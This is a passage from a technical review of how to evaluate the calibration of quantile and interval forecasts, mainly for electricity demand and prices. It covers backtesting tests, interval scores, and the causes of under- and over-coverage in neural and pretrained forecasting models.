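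Errors also persist from one day to the next. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, measured the effect for hourly electricity demand in New England. They corrected the published day-ahead forecast for calendar effects and added a margin of 549 MW on each side. The resulting interval contained 90% of the outcomes in 2024 and 91.2% in 2025. If the order of the hours carried no information, 95% of such results would lie between 89.1% and 90.9%, so a forecaster who assumed this would conclude that the interval was now too wide.

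Zhai and colleagues then estimated the range from the data. They formed 7,913 overlapping pairs of adjacent 424-hour blocks within 2024. They set the margin on the first block of each pair, measured the coverage in the second, and scaled the spread of the results to a full year. The range became 84.4% to 93.5%, which includes 91.2%.

This second range is about five times as wide as the first. By the square-root formula, a year of hourly outcomes therefore held about as much information on coverage as 330 independent hours. Even the wider range may be slightly too narrow. In simulations with similarly persistent errors and 16,384 observations, the method rejected correct intervals in 8–10% of cases instead of the intended 5%. Two standard methods for dependent data did worse, rejecting correct intervals in more than 30% of cases when the errors were most persistent.

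### Kupiec's test of the rate

The usual test of an exceedance rate comes from banking, where a lower quantile of the next day's trading result is called value at risk. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, compared two explanations of the same record of exceedances. Under the first, each outcome had the target probability τ of exceeding the bound. Under the second, it had the probability p̂ = x/n that fits best after the fact, where x is the number of exceedances in n forecasts. The statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

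LR = 2 · [x · ln(p̂/τ) + (n − x) · ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − τ))].

The test statistic is zero when the observed exceedance rate equals the target and grows as the difference between them increases. If the true exceedance rate equals the target and exceedances are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples.

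For example, if a lower bound for demand at 18:00 has 26 exceedances in 365 days, its exceedance rate is 7.1% against a target of 5%. The first term is 26 × ln(0.0712/0.05) = 9.20 and the second is 339 × ln(0.9288/0.95) = −7.66. Twice their sum is 3.08, which is below 3.84, so the test does not reject a true rate of 5%.

That is weak support for the bound, because any count from 11 to 26, or a rate from 3.0% to 7.1%, would have passed. If the true rate were 3.5%, the test would reject 5% in only about one year out of four. The forecaster would need about 1,500 independent days, or four years, for an 80% chance of telling 3.5% from 5%.

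Banks have this difficulty in a worse form because their bounds lie further out in the tail. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, describes a common threshold of eight exceedances in a year of 255 trading days for a bound with a 1% target. Kupiec had found that this threshold would detect a bank that reported its 3% quantile instead of its 1% quantile only 65% of the time, rising to roughly 90% with two years of data. Campbell also describes a simpler statistic, the difference between observed and target rates divided by the sampling error. It can be computed even when there are no exceedances, in which case Kupiec's formula contains the logarithm of zero. An accurate 1% bound has an 8% chance of having no exceedances in a year.

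Kupiec's test can miss errors in the individual bounds when it is applied to both sides combined. With 7 outcomes below the interval and 29 above it in 365 days, 36 lie outside, or 9.9%. Against a target of 10%, the statistic is 0.01, which indicates almost no discrepancy. Separate tests against 5% give 9.4 for the lower bound and 5.7 for the upper one, and both reject the target rate.

### Exceedances that come in clusters

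Kupiec's statistic depends only on the number of exceedances, so 26 exceedances scattered over a year give the same value as 26 on consecutive days in January. In the second case, the bound failed to adjust to a cold spell. Campbell points out that, for banks, a run of large unexpected losses may do more harm than a somewhat larger number spread evenly. If the bound uses all the available information, an exceedance yesterday should not make one today more likely.

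Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most evaluations tested only the overall rate and treated the spread of the errors as constant even when it clearly was not. His test sorts pairs of consecutive days into four groups. Let n₀₁ be the number of times that an exceedance followed a day without one, n₁₁ the number of times that one exceedance followed another, and n₀₀ and n₁₀ the corresponding numbers of days without an exceedance. The exceedance rate is π₀ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) after a quiet day and π₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) after an exceedance. With π for the rate over all pairs, the statistic, which *The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans* (2020) gives in an equivalent form, is

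LR(ind) = 2 · [n₀₀ · ln(1 − π₀) + n₀₁ · ln π₀ + n₁₀ · ln(1 − π₁) + n₁₁ · ln π₁ − (n₀₀ + n₁₀) · ln(1 − π) − (n₀₁ + n₁₁) · ln π].

Suppose that 6 of the 26 exceedances came directly after another one:

| | No exceedance today | Exceedance today | Exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceedance yesterday | 318 | 20 | 5.9% |
| Exceedance yesterday | 20 | 6 | 23.1% |

If the days were independent, about two exceedances would have come the day after another exceedance. The independence statistic is 7.35, above the cut-off of 3.84, so the clustering is unlikely to be chance. Christoffersen's joint test adds this statistic to Kupiec's. The total is 10.43, above the cut-off of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the bound fails the joint test even though it passed Kupiec's test of the exceedance rate.

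The test needs care with electricity demand. A forecaster who issues forecasts for all 24 hours at midnight cannot use the miss at 17:00 to correct the bound for 18:00, so misses will cluster in neighbouring hours even if every quantile is right. *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility* (2013) points out that exceedances of correct forecasts several steps ahead are dependent over the length of the horizon, which breaks the assumptions of likelihood-ratio tests.

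One remedy is to test each hour of the day as its own daily series. This works if yesterday's outcome was known when the forecaster issued today's forecast. Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron (2026), in *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*, make their forecasts at 9:00 on the previous day, when most of that day's demand is still unknown. The test for an evening hour should then compare exceedances two days apart.

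### Testing against everything known beforehand

Christoffersen's test checks for clustering only between consecutive periods. Suppose a lower bound has 18 exceedances in a year, all on Sundays. The yearly rate is 4.9%, and the clustering statistic is only 1.9, because no exceedance directly follows another. The bound passes, although about a third of Sunday outcomes fall below it. In *CAViaR*, Engle and Manganelli (1999) proposed a more general check, the dynamic quantile test. They define a variable, Hit, which equals 1 − τ when the outcome is below the bound and −τ otherwise. If the bound is the true conditional quantile, Hit averages zero and is uncorrelated with everything known when the forecast was made.

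The test is an ordinary regression of Hit on such information. Engle and Manganelli include a constant, several past values of Hit and the bound itself, and suggest adding indicators for calendar years or any other variable under suspicion. For electricity demand, the temperature forecast and public holidays would be obvious additions. Let X be the table of these inputs, with one row for each forecast, and δ̂ the list of fitted coefficients. The statistic is

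DQ = δ̂′X′Xδ̂ / (τ(1 − τ)).

The numerator is the sum of the squared fitted values, so it measures how well the inputs predict exceedances. If the bound is correct, DQ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as X has columns.

If X contains only a constant, the DQ statistic reduces to n(p̂ − τ)²/(τ(1 − τ)), the square of Campbell's simpler statistic. The 26 exceedances in 365 days give 3.46, close to Kupiec's 3.08. If X instead contains an indicator for each half of the year, the test compares the rate in each half with the target. When 10% of outcomes in the winter half and none in the summer half fall below the bound, the yearly rate is exactly 5% and Kupiec's statistic is zero, but DQ is about 19, above the cut-off of 5.99.

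Engle and Manganelli include the bound itself because a useless forecast can pass the other tests. A forecaster could set the lower bound at minus a million gigawatts on 95% of days and at plus a million on the remaining 5%, choosing the days at random. Exactly the right share of outcomes would fall below the bound, and the exceedances wouldn't cluster. The forecast is useless because anyone who sees the bound knows almost for certain whether the outcome will fall below it. A whole interval can pass in the same way if it spans every possible value on 95% of days and contains none on the rest.

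Random noise in a bound has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the outcomes are standard normal and a lower bound averages −1.72 but varies randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 5% of outcomes fall below it overall, but the probability is 7.8% when the noise raises the bound by 0.3 and 2.2% when the noise lowers it by 0.3. A regression that includes the bound can detect this, given enough data.

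A test that uses more information can be better at finding faults. In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026), the dynamic quantile test rejected a 1% bound on share returns over 572 days with a p-value of 0.017, while Christoffersen's test gave 0.137. In a calibration exercise in the same work, Christoffersen's test detected moderate clustering only 42.6% of the time at this level. The rejection is not very solid evidence either, because only about six exceedances were expected in 572 days and the chi-squared approximation is rough for so few.

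### Right on average and wrong at every hour

An interval can have the right marginal exceedance rate even if its rate is wrong in every individual situation. For example, a lower bound might always lie the same distance below the central forecast, while the errors are normal with a standard deviation twice as large in the 12 daytime hours as in the 12 night hours. A distance of 2.6 night-time standard deviations then gives the target exceedance rate of 5% over the whole day, but the rate is 0.4% at every night hour and 9.6% at every daytime hour.

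The direct check is to count exceedances again by hour of the day, season, forecast horizon and series. A pooled rate of 5% across 35 countries could be the average of 2% in about half of them and 8% in the rest. The effects of hour and horizon can be hard to separate. ES-dRNN always forecasts from midnight, so its forecast for 18:00 is always 18 hours ahead, and a high exceedance rate at that hour could be due to the hour or the horizon. Forecasting two days ahead helps to separate the two effects, because each hour is then forecast at two horizons.

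Smaller groups give less certain rates. The sampling errors below are for a target of 5%, counting one outcome per day and treating the days as independent:

| Group | Outcomes | Sampling error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of the day in one season | 91 | 2.3 |
| One hour of the day in one year | 365 | 1.1 |
| One hour of the day in four years | 1,461 | 0.6 |
| One hour of the day in 35 countries, one year | about 12,800 | 0.2 |

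The last row is optimistic, because neighbouring countries share weather and holidays. With one season of data, the forecaster can barely distinguish a rate of 9% from one of 5%, so finer checks need several years or several series.

A forecaster who also tests both bounds separately for each of 24 hours runs 48 tests, and at the 5% significance level should expect two or three rejections even if every quantile is correct. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, instead developed tests that assess several horizons and quantile levels together. Another summary is the multiaccuracy error, the largest average miss over a chosen set of groups.

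The groups must use only information that was available before the outcome. If the forecaster instead selects days when demand turned out to be extremely high, far more than 5% of outcomes will lie above even a perfect upper bound. Days with an extreme temperature forecast are a fair group. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) computes coverage separately for heatwaves and cold snaps. Operators need the interval most during such events, although these provide few independent days.

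Exceedance rates are also worth checking separately by period, because an average over periods when the intervals are too narrow and periods when they are too wide partly hides both errors. For 90% intervals around the New York grid operator's day-ahead demand forecasts, *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) reports that one method's coverage was 83.3% in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019. In 2016, then, 16.7% of outcomes fell outside the intervals instead of the intended 10%. Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann (2024), in *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks*, found a similar change in European gas prices. Their neural networks' intervals were generally too narrow during the price shock from summer 2022 to spring 2023 and too wide afterwards.

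### Reliability diagrams

When a model outputs many quantiles, a plot is easier to read than a list of rates. The simplest reliability diagram plots the share of outcomes at or below each forecast quantile against the quantile's target level. Correct rates lie on the diagonal. If the forecast distribution is too narrow, the points lie above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones, for example 0.08 at level 0.05 and 0.92 at level 0.95. If the forecasts are too high throughout, all the points lie above the diagonal. Chung and Rumack (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, draw the diagram for 100 evenly spaced levels and summarise it by the average distance from the diagonal.

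This diagram shows only marginal rates, so the bound with 0.4% at night and 9.6% in the daytime would sit exactly on the diagonal. A second kind of diagram shows one quantile level in more detail. *Interpretable random forest models through forward variable selection* (2020) uses it for weather forecasts, sorting the forecasts of, say, the 0.25 quantile by size, dividing them into equal bins, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the 0.25 quantile of the outcomes in that bin. For a lower bound on demand, the plot might show that bounds near 40 GW are right while bounds near 60 GW are 2 GW too high.

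The choice of bins affects the result, especially for tail quantiles, which need many outcomes per bin. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, replace the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The method merges neighbouring forecasts whenever their outcomes would make the curve decrease, so the data determine the grouping.

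Gneiting and Resin call a quantile forecast conditionally calibrated if, among all cases with the same forecast value, that value is the corresponding quantile of the outcomes. For example, among all cases with a lower bound of 46 GW, the 0.05 quantile of the outcomes should be 46 GW. This is stricter than requiring a correct marginal rate but weaker than requiring a correct rate in every situation. If mild Sundays and cold Tuesdays have the same bound, errors in opposite directions can still cancel.

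### Sharpness and the interval score

Correct exceedance rates do not make an interval informative. Gneiting and Resin give an example in which the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, and μ varies from case to case with a standard normal distribution. One forecaster knows μ and issues a 90% interval of μ ± 1.64. The other knows nothing about the individual case and always issues 0 ± 2.33. For both intervals, 5% of outcomes fall below and 5% fall above. Both are also conditionally calibrated, but the second interval is 41% wider.

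A forecast's sharpness is how concentrated it is, and statisticians usually measure it for intervals by average width. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* proposes maximising sharpness subject to calibration, so a narrower interval is better only if its stated probabilities are right.

The interval score combines the two in one number. For an interval from l to u with a target coverage of 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

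- u − l when y lies inside,
- u − l + (2/α)(l − y) when y lies below,
- u − l + (2/α)(y − u) when y lies above.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and each gigawatt by which demand falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 GW of width. An interval of 46 to 55 GW scores 9 if demand is 50 GW, and 9 + 20 × 2 = 49 if demand is 57 GW.

The score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two bounds, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. When y is inside the interval, the lower bound's loss is (α/2)(y − l) and the upper bound's is (α/2)(u − y). They add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. When y is below the interval, the upper bound's loss is still (α/2)(u − y), but the lower bound's is now (1 − α/2)(l − y). Since u − y = (u − l) + (l − y), the sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty. When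 y is above the interval, the same argument holds with the roles of the bounds swapped. In the example with demand of 57 GW, the upper bound's loss is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55 and the lower bound's is 0.95 × 2 = 1.90, so the score is 20 × 2.45 = 49.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) extends the score to several intervals by taking a weighted sum. According to *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023), this weighted interval score is a weighted sum of pinball losses, and it approximates the CRPS when all quantile levels have equal weights. Training a model with the pinball loss therefore minimises the score that many forecasters use to judge intervals.

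The interval score is also a poor check of exceedance rates because, like the pinball loss, it is flat near its minimum. With standard normal outcomes, widening the correct 90% interval until only 3.5% of outcomes fall beyond each end adds 0.33 to the width but reduces the average penalty by 0.28, so the total hardly changes. Reporting the width and the penalty separately is more informative than reporting only their total.

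The pinball score of a single bound is also noisy. Browell and Fasiolo (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, consider the pinball scores of individual tail quantiles unsuitable for choosing between forecasting systems, because so few observations fall in the tails. They add that calibration needs a separate check when one uses either the pinball score or the interval width.

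Gneiting and Resin split the average score into three parts that make this separation explicit:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. Miscalibration is how much the score would fall if each forecast were replaced by the correct quantile for the cases with that forecast. Discrimination is how much lower these corrected forecasts score than the constant one. Suppose the forecaster in their example, who knows μ, issues the 0.035 quantile as the 0.05 quantile. The expected pinball loss is then 0.1044, which is 0.0013 for miscalibration, minus 0.0427 for discrimination, plus 0.1458 for uncertainty. The error in the exceedance rate is 30% of the target, but it raises the score by only about one thirtieth of the amount by which knowing μ lowers it.

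### Better scores with worse exceedance rates

In *From electricity prices to profits*, Weron and Maciejowska (2026) tested 95% intervals for day-ahead electricity prices in Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024, and found that different methods did best on accuracy and on exceedance rates. One method was a quantile regression with a point forecast as its only input. Another, historical simulation, added the errors of the latest 182 days to the point forecast. They applied Kupiec's test to each hour of the day. At the usual 5% significance level, an hour passes if its coverage over the three years is between 93.7% and 96.2%.

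| | Coverage | Hours that pass | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, quantile regression | 93.43% | 11 of 24 | 17.2 |
| Germany, historical simulation | 94.45% | 23 of 24 | 17.8 |
| Spain, quantile regression | 93.52% | 9 of 24 | 12.8 |
| Spain, historical simulation | 94.92% | 24 of 24 | 12.9 |

Quantile regression had the better CRPS in both countries but failed the coverage test in more than half of the hours. It probably scored better because its intervals can widen when the forecast price is high, while historical simulation gives every forecast on a given day and hour the same spread of errors. Averaging point forecasts from several training windows improved the German CRPS of quantile regression by another 6%, but the number of hours that passed stayed at 11. Weron and Maciejowska tested total coverage, so an interval with 1% of outcomes below and 4% above would also have passed.

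Chęć and colleagues evaluated day-ahead demand forecasts for Germany, Poland and New England over five years, and ranked the methods by pinball score without reporting exceedance rates. With their improved point forecasts as input, the best method for Germany models the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and it scored 2.6% better than quantile regression across 99 levels. A significance test confirmed this gain in accuracy, but a grid operator can't determine from it whether 5% or 7% of outcomes will lie above the 0.95 quantile.

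## Why do realised exceedance rates miss the levels used in training?

The share of outcomes below a predicted quantile is close to the training level on the data used for fitting, but it can be far off on new data. For example, 8% of new outcomes might fall below a model's predicted 0.05 quantile, or only 2%. Fitting to limited data tends to make intervals too narrow, changes over time can make them too narrow or too wide, and a few practices make them too wide. Several of these causes usually act at once, so one can rarely tell from the measured rate alone which is responsible.

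### Estimation error

No model finds exactly the right coefficients from a finite amount of data. Bai and colleagues calculated what this does to coverage in a very favourable case. The true quantile is a linear function of normally distributed inputs, the model is linear too, and the observations are independent. With d inputs and n observations, they proved that a model trained at a level q above 0.5 has a coverage on new data of about

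q − (q − ½) · d/n

when d and n are both large and d/n is small. With q = 0.9 and ten observations per input, the coverage is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86. Earlier theory bounded the size of the coverage error but did not give its direction.

The same result applies symmetrically to lower quantiles. At q = 0.05 and d/n = 0.1, about 9.5% of new outcomes fall below the bound, nearly twice the intended share. An interval with this error on both sides covers 81% of outcomes instead of 90%. With 20 inputs and a year of hourly data, however, d/n is only 0.002 and 5.1% of outcomes fall below the bound. Estimation error therefore matters little for a small linear model with a long record, although neighbouring hours are not independent and the theorem does not cover dependent data.

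Errors in the coefficients put the bound too high in some situations and too low in others, and their effects on coverage do not cancel. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed and an error in the temperature coefficient puts a 0.95 quantile 0.3 standard deviations too high on cold days and 0.3 too low on mild days. Then 2.6% of outcomes exceed the bound on cold days and 8.9% on mild days. If cold and mild days are equally common, the overall rate is 5.8% instead of the intended 5%. Outcomes become sparser towards the tail, so lowering the bound adds more exceedances than raising it by the same amount removes.

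The size of the effect follows from standard large-sample theory. Let f be the density of the noise at the quantile and f′ the slope of the density there, which is negative in the upper tail. Errors in the coefficients change the coverage by about

½ · f′ · q(1 − q)/f² · d/n.

The intercept has an error of its own. From the formula that Bai and colleagues derived for it, the change in coverage is

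−½ · f′ · q(1 − q)/f² · d/n − (q − ½) · d/n.

The terms containing the density cancel in the sum, so the theorem holds whatever the shape of the noise. For normal noise, q = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, errors in the coefficients reduce coverage by 3.3 percentage points and the intercept reduces it by another 0.7. If the upper tail decays exponentially instead, errors in the coefficients reduce coverage by 4.5 points and the intercept raises it by 0.5. The intercept can therefore raise or reduce coverage, but for noise with a single symmetric peak, errors in the coefficients always reduce the coverage of a high quantile.

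The problem is worst when a model has more inputs than observations. Bai and colleagues showed that gradient descent then fits every training point exactly, and that the model's coverage on new data is close to 50% whatever level the forecaster used in training.

### From linear models to networks

Bai and colleagues also trained models for the 0.9 quantile on six real datasets, using 80% of each for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They compared a linear model with networks that had 64 or 512 units in each hidden layer. In a fourth model, they froze the hidden layers of the wide network at their random starting values and trained only the last layer. These are the coverages for four of the datasets, which concern crime rates, bicycle hire, school achievement and medical spending:

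| Dataset | Training outcomes | Inputs | Linear | 64 units | 512 units | 512 units, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Bike | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Star | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| MEPS 21 | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

Across all six datasets, the linear model covered 88.6–90.1% of outcomes, close to the target, while the wide network covered 63.1–87.7%. At a training level of 0.95, 26% of outcomes on Community exceeded the wide network's bound instead of 5%. The wide network did much worse on MEPS 21 than on Bike, even though MEPS 21 has more training outcomes, but MEPS 21 also has many more inputs.

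The formula for linear models correctly predicts the direction of the miss here, but not its size. The wide network has about 315,000 weights on Community, and using that number for d would give a meaningless coverage far below zero. With a frozen network, training sets only 513 weights, for which the formula gives 77%, but the measured coverage was 87.9%. The formula can be wrong even for a linear model. On a subset of another medical dataset with five observations per input, it gives 82%, while the measured coverage was 87%. Bai and colleagues got almost the same figure after replacing the outcomes with artificial ones from an exactly linear model, so a wrong model shape does not explain the gap. The gap may arise because the inputs are survey answers, which are unlikely to follow the normal distribution that the theorem assumes. Given these errors, a training level chosen by solving the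 formula for the target rate may not achieve that rate.

The experiments used independent observations, not time series, and simple networks from 2021. Bai and colleagues trained for 1,500 passes through the data and did not test whether stopping earlier would have helped. The very low coverages therefore show how much overfitting can reduce coverage when nothing limits it, and a carefully trained forecaster should do better.

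Something similar happens with electricity demand. To illustrate overconfidence, Manzoni and Baviera (2024), in *Tailoring the Tails*, plotted the coverage of intervals for hourly demand in New England on the training and test sets. Their remedy is a loss that penalises width less. For a 90% interval, the usual loss is 0.05 times the width plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside. They multiply the width term by 1 − λ, for some λ between 0 and 1. The lower bound that minimises the expected loss is then the 0.05 · (1 − λ) quantile. With λ = 0.3, this is the 0.035 quantile, so the same bounds minimise the new expected loss and the expected pinball losses at levels 0.035 and 0.965.

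### Regularisation and early stopping

The results for the frozen network suggest that restraining a network reduces overfitting. If a restrained network can still move its bounds up and down freely, the bounds will be wrong in particular situations but close to right on average.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also pull the bounds inwards. If it also applies to the constants in the last layer, it draws a network's outputs towards zero. In ES-dRNN, an output of zero corresponds to ordinary demand for that time of the week, so strong weight decay on those constants would bring both bounds closer to the centre and increase exceedances on both sides.

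The effect of early stopping depends on where the bounds start. The slope of the expected loss is F(u) − q, where F(u) is the probability of an outcome below the bound u. For a lower bound trained at q = 0.05, the slope is 0.45 when the bound is at the median, but only 0.05 when 10% of outcomes lie below it. A bound that starts at the centre therefore moves out quickly and then slows down, so stopping early leaves it too far in. If the bound starts below nearly all the outcomes, the slope is never more than 0.05 in size as the bound moves in, so stopping early leaves the interval too wide. Networks usually start with outputs near zero, which is close to the centre of a normalised series, so early stopping is more likely to make the interval too narrow.

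Early stopping thus reduces one cause of narrow intervals but can add another, by ending training before the bounds have moved far enough out. Forecasters usually stop when the validation loss no longer falls, but this loss is so flat near its minimum that it is barely higher when a bound is still slightly too far in.

### Change between training and test periods

A model can learn the quantiles of its training period perfectly and still miss the target rates if the distribution of outcomes changes afterwards. If errors are normal, a 20% rise in their standard deviation increases the rate beyond each bound from 5% to 8.5%, while a 20% fall reduces it to 2.0%. A shift in the level of demand affects the two sides differently. If demand rises by 0.3 standard deviations and the forecasts do not change, 8.9% of outcomes lie above the upper bound and 2.6% below the lower one. The total is 11.5%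 instead of 10%, so a shift in either direction reduces coverage.

Forecasters often respond to change by training only on recent data, which leaves fewer observations and increases the estimation error. In *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2023) forecast South Australian prices from 2018 to 2021 with quantile regression forests, which estimate quantiles from many decision trees. They retrained the forests every day on the latest month, three months or year of data, and the 90% intervals covered 80.0%, 83.1% and 84.1% of prices respectively. Over the four years, then, having more data improved coverage more than including older data reduced it. In early 2020, however, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the one-month model's median forecasts were temporarily more accurate than the one-year model's.

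Besides drift and estimation error, the treatment of price spikes probably explains part of the low coverage. Cornell and colleagues replaced extreme spikes in the training data with the most recent ordinary price, which improved most of the quantile forecasts, but the test data still contained spikes. A model trained without spikes will place its outer bounds too close to the centre.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) indicates how much errors in the quantile forecasts of pretrained models change over time. The researchers corrected the quantile levels using a fifth of the forecasts for each dataset and tested the correction on the rest. It removed 67% of the average error in the exceedance rates when they chose that fifth at random, but only 37% when they used the earliest fifth, as a forecaster would have to. Some of the difference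 may arise because randomly chosen forecasts are close in time to test forecasts, but a good part of the error evidently changes from one period to the next.

### One model for many series

A network trained on many series at once has to learn how uncertain each one is. If it can't distinguish calm series from volatile ones, it gives them all similar margins. The exceedance rate is then too low in the calm series and too high in the volatile ones, although the average across all series can still be right.

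ES-dRNN is partly protected from this problem because its inputs contain information on each country's recent volatility and size. The protection is weaker when the test series differ from the training series. A model trained mostly on calm series will give intervals that are too narrow for volatile ones, and its average exceedance rate will then be wrong too.

Errors at different hours of the day can also cancel when forecasts are pooled. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports an example from the model Moirai-Small, which forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. With all forecasts pooled, the share of outcomes below a quantile was wrong by an average of 0.8 percentage points across nine quantile levels, but at individual hours it was wrong by up to 38 points.

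Errors in high forecasts also cancelled errors in low ones. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, rather than 10%. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, 29% of traffic speeds exceeded its 0.9 quantile. Forecasts from other models and on other datasets also tended to be too extreme in both directions. Estimation error would produce this pattern, because an unusually high bound is often high partly by mistake, so more outcomes fall below it.

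### Averaging several networks

Averaging the forecasts of many networks, as Smyl and colleagues did with 100, reduces the part of the error that differs between them. If the bounds of a single network have a random error of 0.3 standard deviations around the right value, 5.8% of outcomes fall beyond each bound. Averaging 100 networks lowers this rate to 5.0% if their errors are independent. But all the networks are trained on the same data, so they have some errors in common. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, the rate falls only to 5.4%.

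A training level that is right for one network can therefore be wrong for an average of many. Suppose each network's lower bound has a random error of 0.3 standard deviations, and a forecaster has moved the bounds outwards until single networks have an exceedance rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, averaging the bounds lowers the rate to 4.3%. The forecaster should choose the level by checking the averaged forecast.

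Averaging can also make an interval too narrow. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, point out that averaging the quantiles of several methods gives a narrower distribution than mixing their probabilities when the methods disagree. For example, two forecasts of demand might both be normal with a standard deviation of 1 GW, one centred on 49 GW and the other on 51 GW. Averaging their bounds gives a 90% interval from 48.4 to 51.6 GW. Mixing the forecasts with equal weight gives one from 47.7 to 52.3 GW, which is 39% wider. The narrower interval is right if the forecasts differ only through random errors that cancel, but the wider one is safer if their disagreement reflects uncertainty that neither includes.

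Cornell and colleagues fitted a quantile regression to the forecasts of several models, including models trained on different periods, instead of taking a plain average. Coverage of the 90% interval was 85.8%, compared with 84.1% for the best single models. The combination got closer to the target at all four interval levels they tested, but every interval was still too narrow.

### Intervals that come out too wide

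One cause of over-coverage is a correction that makes forecasts more accurate without narrowing the intervals. Cornell and colleagues shifted all their quantiles up or down each midnight, depending on whether the latest prices were above or below the forecast. This made the forecasts for the first hours of the day more accurate, but the interval widths still reflected the larger errors from before the shift. As a result, coverage was too high early in the day, although it was too low for the rest of it.

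A badly chosen distribution can have the same effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, researchers attached different output layers to the same pretrained models, and the layer that produced a normal distribution gave consistently wide intervals that contained too many outcomes. They suspected that the normal distribution was not flexible enough. Heavy-tailed errors could cause this problem. If errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a normal distribution with the same variance has an 80% interval that contains 89% of outcomes, because rare large errors inflate the variance. Its 99% interval contains only 98%. The layer trained with the pinball loss assumes no particular distribution and avoided the problem.

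Repeated values can make even a perfect forecast appear to over-cover. At night, solar output is always zero, so all its quantiles are zero, no outcome lies beyond either bound, and the exceedance rate is 0% instead of 5%. Sales of slow-moving products can have the same problem. In one dataset of car parts, 79% of the values are zero. Electricity demand for a whole country has no such repeated value.

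### How far off are current forecasters?

*Beyond Accuracy* compares five pretrained models on six datasets by the average gap between each quantile level and the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. The gap was around 5 percentage points or less on every dataset except one on patents, and the models' intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide. The neural network N-BEATS and the statistical model ARIMA, which were fitted to each dataset separately, gave intervals that were consistently too wide. The researchers suggest that pretrained models avoid overconfidence because most of them minimise the pinball loss or something close to it.

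The larger comparison of 14 pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations only partly supports this explanation. The five models that output quantiles directly had average gaps of 5.0 to 7.4 points. Five models that output a parametric distribution did about as well, at 4.8 to 5.4 points, without using the pinball loss. Chronos-T5, which predicts the probability of each bin, had gaps of about 10 points, and Sundial, which generates sample paths, had 15. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. The gaps were about 40% larger on average when measured separately for each step ahead.

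Models that use their own forecasts as inputs are particularly weak over long horizons. If such a model treats its median forecast as an observation, it ignores the uncertainty accumulated so far. *Beyond Accuracy* found that all such models were overconfident over long horizons, even with methods that carry some of the uncertainty forward. Models that forecast the whole period at once tended to do better.

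Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, found more under-coverage. They tested six pretrained models and several others on data from January 2026 onwards, so that the pretrained models could not have seen the outcomes. Here is the coverage of their 80% intervals for four kinds of data:

| | Danish electricity, hourly | Weather, hourly | Wikipedia page views, daily | Exchange rates, daily |
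|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained models | 62–69% | 73–76% | 74–82% | 66–76% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 61% | 76% | 84% | 63% |
| N-BEATS | 65% | 78% | 78% | 55% |
| ARIMA | 74% | 72% | 96% | 88% |
| Theta (statistical method) | 86% | 85% | 97% | 87% |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that pretrained models are overconfident and classical methods cautious in every domain they studied, but their own figures include exceptions. ARIMA's intervals were too narrow for electricity and weather, and those of one pretrained model, TimesFM, covered 82% of values for daily page views. N-BEATS's intervals were too narrow on all four kinds of data in the table, the opposite of the result in *Beyond Accuracy*.

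The electricity figures are also less certain than one would expect from 46 series. Every forecast started on 1 January 2026 and ran for 48 hours, so the test covers only New Year's Day and the day after in a single country, and all the series share the same weather and holiday. One pretrained model, TimesFM-3, may also have been trained on data from the test period. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that all the pretrained models came out before that period, but Ebrahim and colleagues date TimesFM-3's release to 31 August 2026.

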